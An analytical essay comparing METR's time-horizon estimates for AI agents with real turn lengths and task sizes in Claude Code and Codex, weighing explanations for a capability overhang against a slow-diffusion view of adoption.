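Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, about 6.9 times as long as a 42-minute turn. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it does nearly five hours of human work in such a turn, and the gap between turn length and horizon disappears for the longest turns. A factor of seven is plausible, since METR describes agents as typically "several times faster" than people.

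| Speed of the agent | Human work in a 45-second turn | Human work in a 42-minute turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as a person | 45 seconds | 42 minutes |
| 3 times as fast | 2 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 7 times as fast | 5 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| 15 times as fast | 11 minutes | 10.5 hours |

The median turn lasts 45 seconds. Claude would have to work 385 times as fast as a person to reach the horizon of 289 minutes of human work in that time, so the median turn is far below the horizon at any believable speed. If there is an overhang, it is in ordinary requests, and the most ambitious users may have none.

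The factor of seven is very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the agent might have to work anywhere from 2.6 to 29 times as fast as a person to close the gap.

No single speed fits every turn, either, because a faster model doesn't make tests run faster. Suppose the developer with the online shop needs three hours for a job, including half an hour of waiting for tests. An agent that reads and writes ten times as fast would need 15 minutes plus the same half hour, so it would be four times as fast overall. If two of the three hours were spent waiting for tests, the agent would need 126 minutes and would be only 1.4 times as fast. At that rate, a 42-minute turn covers work that would take the developer an hour.

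METR's "several times faster" also applies only to tasks the agent completes. A long turn in real use may come from a stuck agent, like the Copilot turns in which tools kept failing and the agent kept retrying. Multiplying such a turn by seven credits the agent with hours of work it never finished.

Other errors make the tasks people give agents look smaller than they are. METR gives the agent a whole task and no help, but in real use one task may take several turns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's data on its own researchers, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At seven times human speed, an agent would finish a six-hour task in about 51 minutes. If the user stops the agent halfway to correct it, the log shows two turns of about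 26 minutes each, and neither indicates the size of the whole task.

Newer figures give a similar ratio. In the company records that jellyfishresearch collected in spring 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn for Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. METR estimated that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, 7 to 10 times as long. But the turn times include idle gaps, and Cotra warns against taking the 12 hours literally.

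### Asking for more than 50% success

Few people would give an agent an afternoon's work if it failed half the time, so the 80% horizon is also relevant. Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, which is shorter than 42 minutes even before allowing for Claude's speed. At seven times human speed, Claude would do 27 minutes of human work in about four minutes, so the longest turns in Claude Code went far beyond what the model could do with 80% reliability.

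The 50% and 80% horizons determine METR's fitted curve for the model, so they also imply horizons for stricter standards:

| Chance of success | Human time for the task | Agent time at 7 times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | About 1 minute |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | About 15 seconds |

The median turn of 45 seconds falls between the last two rows. If people made only requests they expected the agent to complete at least nine times out of ten, their turns would be about as short as the ones Anthropic measured, so on this calculation the typical user has no overhang.

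But the last two rows are much less reliable than the first two. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 95% horizon has the same problems to a lesser degree. METR's correction in March 2026 also made its curves steeper, which lengthens the horizons for high success rates.

The curve may have the wrong shape for short tasks too. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get barely harder for AI as the time they take a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If so, someone who trusts an agent with a five-minute task has little reason not to give it a 25-minute one. The need for reliability could then explain why people don't give agents a whole afternoon's work, but not why their ordinary requests are so small.

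### Whether run length is growing as fast as the horizon

The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from 25 to 45 minutes in just over three months, a doubling time of about four months. This is close to METR's trend for recent models, and Latent Space called the two charts "directionally similar".

The match with METR's trend depends on where the run-length series ends. The series peaked in early January and had fallen to about 42 minutes by mid-February, when the study appeared. Over the whole period to mid-February, the doubling time is about six months. The median turn length didn't grow, so a chart of it wouldn't show the growth in METR's chart.

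If the longest turns had kept doubling every four months from early January, the 99.9th percentile would have reached 90 minutes in early May and about five hours by early December. The 94 minutes that jellyfishresearch found in the spring can't extend Anthropic's series, because it comes from different users and a different way of counting, though it seems to fit the projection. Anthropic could test the projection by publishing its current 99.9th percentile.

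The comparison's weaknesses are mostly in the usage data. The turn series covers one product for under five months, a period that included a holiday and a surge of new users. The horizon's doubling time held up well in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

Even a longer and better series would not account for the model's speed. If a new model works twice as fast and users give it tasks that are twice as large, turns stay the same length even though people are delegating twice as much. Turns would also get longer if the model spent more time reasoning about the same tasks. Comparing how fast the two numbers grow doesn't avoid the problem with units described in Anthropic's footnote.

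### The human time of Codex requests

To avoid that problem, researchers can estimate how long a person would need for the tasks that users delegate. Johnston and colleagues did this for Codex by having gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read users' requests and estimate how many minutes an experienced person would need without AI. They told the model to count only active work, leaving out approvals, software builds and other waiting.

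| Estimated human time | Users with at least one such request, December 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| More than 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The share of users with an eight-hour request rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. The following month, 2.1% of users requested more than eight hours of work, which is about three times that horizon or more.

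People's largest requests also seem to have grown faster than the horizon. By May, about a quarter of users had made a request of over eight hours. In December, the size that a quarter of users exceeded must have been between one and eight hours, probably nearer to one. If it was an hour and a half, it grew about fivefold in five months, doubling roughly every two months. METR's latest doubling time for the horizon is 3.6 months.

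Part of that growth may come from people using Codex more, because a user needs only one large request in a month to be counted. If every request had the same chance of being large, the rise in the one-hour share would have required users to send 2.8 times as many requests in May as in December. That increase is quite possible, but it would have raised the eight-hour share only to 5.7%. Raising it to 25.6% would have required 14 times as many requests. Users were therefore probably asking for larger tasks, although real users vary more than this calculation assumes.

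OpenAI describes the estimates as directional rather than exact. Johnston and colleagues tested the AI judge on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. The judge can therefore tell easy problems from hard ones, but contest problems are short, so the test is weak evidence that it can recognise eight hours of work. The judge also had access to the transcripts. If a long response from Codex made the task look bigger, newer models that write more would seem to receive larger requests.

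An eight-hour request may also be a short task in METR's sense. If the shop's developer asks for 200 product descriptions that would each take a person three minutes, the judge should estimate ten hours, but METR would count the request as a three-minute task done 200 times.

The sample covers 0.1% of personal accounts, and only those whose owners let OpenAI train models on their data. It leaves out business users, who may delegate larger or smaller tasks. Johnston and colleagues measured what people asked for and did not check whether Codex succeeded.

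In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published some success rates in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports from the follow-up that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

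That 46% is much lower than METR's results suggest. By November, the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours. A model with that horizon and a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's should complete about 82% of three-hour tasks. The share at OpenAI was under half, so the 50% horizon for unassisted work there was probably around three hours.

OpenAI's standard may be stricter in one respect, because a researcher who steps in to save time turns a possible unassisted success into an assisted one, while nobody steps in during METR's tests. Even so, the difference is large and fits the results Hong got on real tasks at Epoch AI. Much of the ability that seems to go unused may exist only on tasks as clearly specified as METR's.

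### Why people might delegate less than agents can do

The median run length may be flat because people mostly need small tasks done. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of work. Users seem to start with the main job and then request small changes, so someone who delegates a full day's work every morning may still produce mostly short turns. This explanation fits well, but there is no published count of the long tasks that people could delegate and still do by hand.

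Delegating can be worthwhile even when the agent's success rate is low. Suppose the shop's developer has a job that takes five hours by hand and that the agent completes half the time. The developer spends an hour checking the result and does the job by hand if the agent failed. That takes 3.5 hours on average, which saves an hour and a half. But if one delegated job in ten contains a mistake that the check misses, and each mistake takes 16 hours to repair, the average rises to 5.1 hours, slightly more than doing the job by hand.

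Failures matter most when they take a lot of work to find or are easy to miss. Anthropic notes that software is comparatively easy to test and review, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. Users can make checking easier by splitting a job into smaller requests, which delegates the same amount of work in shorter turns.

Trust may also take time to develop. Experienced Claude Code users run more sessions without any manual approval, which is consistent with trust growing over time, but the heaviest users may have been more trusting from the start.

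Another possibility is that default settings kept people from running agents for longer, at least until auto mode became Claude Code's default. Codex offers a rough comparison because its recommended setting causes few prompts. The median user outside OpenAI still ran it only intermittently during the day. Having few prompts evidently isn't enough to make most people use an agent continuously, though the comparison doesn't show whether it lengthens individual turns.

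Long runs also cost money. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers' coding agents used up to $23,000 of computing a day. Few people outside an AI company could afford that, even if they fully trusted the agent.

These explanations predict different things:

| Possible cause of the gap | What should happen if it matters most | Data that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People mostly need short tasks | They have few long tasks left to delegate | Everything on a team's task list, including work done by hand |
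| Agents fail too often | The same users delegate larger tasks soon after a more reliable model arrives | Task sizes and success rates for each model |
| Checking takes too long | People delegate larger tasks when automatic tests can check the result | Similar projects with and without good tests |
| Trust lags | Each person delegates larger tasks over time, even with the same model | The same users followed from their first session |
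| Defaults hold people back | Runs get longer as soon as the default changes | Turn lengths before and after 14 August 2026, with waits for approval removed |
| Long runs cost too much | Task sizes rise when prices fall or usage limits increase | The same users before and after a price change |

Several causes can act together, and a single change can affect more than one of them. Auto mode removed prompts, but it also encouraged the model to ask fewer questions, and a user might trust the agent more because a classifier was checking its actions. A company could separate some of these effects by randomly giving some users auto mode, others an automatic review of the finished work, and others a record of how often the agent had succeeded at similar tasks. It would then compare the groups by how long their successfully delegated tasks would take a human.

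### Unused capability or slow diffusion

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that people aren't using much of what AI can already do. In a January 2026 report, OpenAI wrote that a "capability overhang" was growing because innovation was outpacing adoption, and urged countries to make better use of existing AI. As evidence of progress, it cited the length of tasks that AI could perform, which was doubling roughly every seven months. OpenAI's argument is broader than Anthropic's because it covers how widely people use AI, not only how long agents run by themselves.

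Both companies sell agents and would profit if people used them more. They also have the data that could test the claim, such as how often agents succeed at tasks of each length that ordinary customers delegate to them.

The most persuasive evidence for unused capability is the difference between OpenAI's staff and everyone else. Johnston and colleagues point out that if adoption depended only on what models can do, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways. But in June 2026, almost all OpenAI workers used Codex, compared with 17.3% of people on business accounts and fewer than 1% on personal accounts. (These are shares of people who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days.)

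OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters also switched to Codex quickly. In January, it produced almost none of their AI-generated text. Its share rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. During this period, the company was holding training sessions and collecting feedback on how staff used Codex. Other companies might see a similar change if they made the same effort.

However, using an agent heavily doesn't mean it can work alone. OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users of agents, and their agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The amount of text an agent produces is also a poor measure of how much of it was useful.

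The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known proponents of the slow-diffusion view. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations change much more slowly than the technology improves. On this view, a gap between test results and everyday use is normal. Closing it requires building reliable products and reorganising work around them, as well as persuading people to trust the agent.

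Kapoor's later comments fit the same argument. According to Newsroom America, after METR's November update showed that models did much worse at tasks requiring judgment, Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise.

Johnston and colleagues also compare agents with electricity, drawing on a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David. Early electric factories replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came when firms switched to many small motors and rearranged the factory floor, which took decades. A developer who gives one agent one request and waits for the answer may be at the first stage. Some OpenAI employees, who assign work to five or more agents at once, have started to reorganise their work around the technology.

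Johnston and colleagues think agents could spread faster than electricity did, because trying a new way of working costs far less than rebuilding a factory. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The share of users who used a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of task, rose from 5.4% in early March to 26.6% in mid-June.

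All of these figures are consistent with slow diffusion. Installing an agent takes minutes, but a company may need years to change how it reviews code or who is responsible for mistakes. Johnston and colleagues themselves cite Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose research indicates that large gains on individual coding tasks may lead to smaller gains in finished software, because people still have to do the later steps.

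Both views accept that use lags behind ability. They disagree about how much of that ability would be useful in ordinary work and how quickly people could put it to use. The change to auto mode gives one test. If runs became longer and people then rejected or repaired more of the work, the old limits on independence were probably sensible, and the overhang was smaller than Anthropic thought. It would also count against the overhang if METR's horizon kept doubling while agents' unaided success on real tasks barely improved.

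Johnston and colleagues write that outside organisations' use of Codex in June 2026 looked quite similar to OpenAI's own in the second half of 2025, a lag of a year or less. If those organisations reach OpenAI's mid-2026 level by mid-2027, including in their legal and recruiting departments, the slow-diffusion view's forecast of decades will look wrong for this kind of work. A test of this would have to count tasks that agents complete to a usable standard, since people can ask for eight hours of work long before an agent can deliver it.
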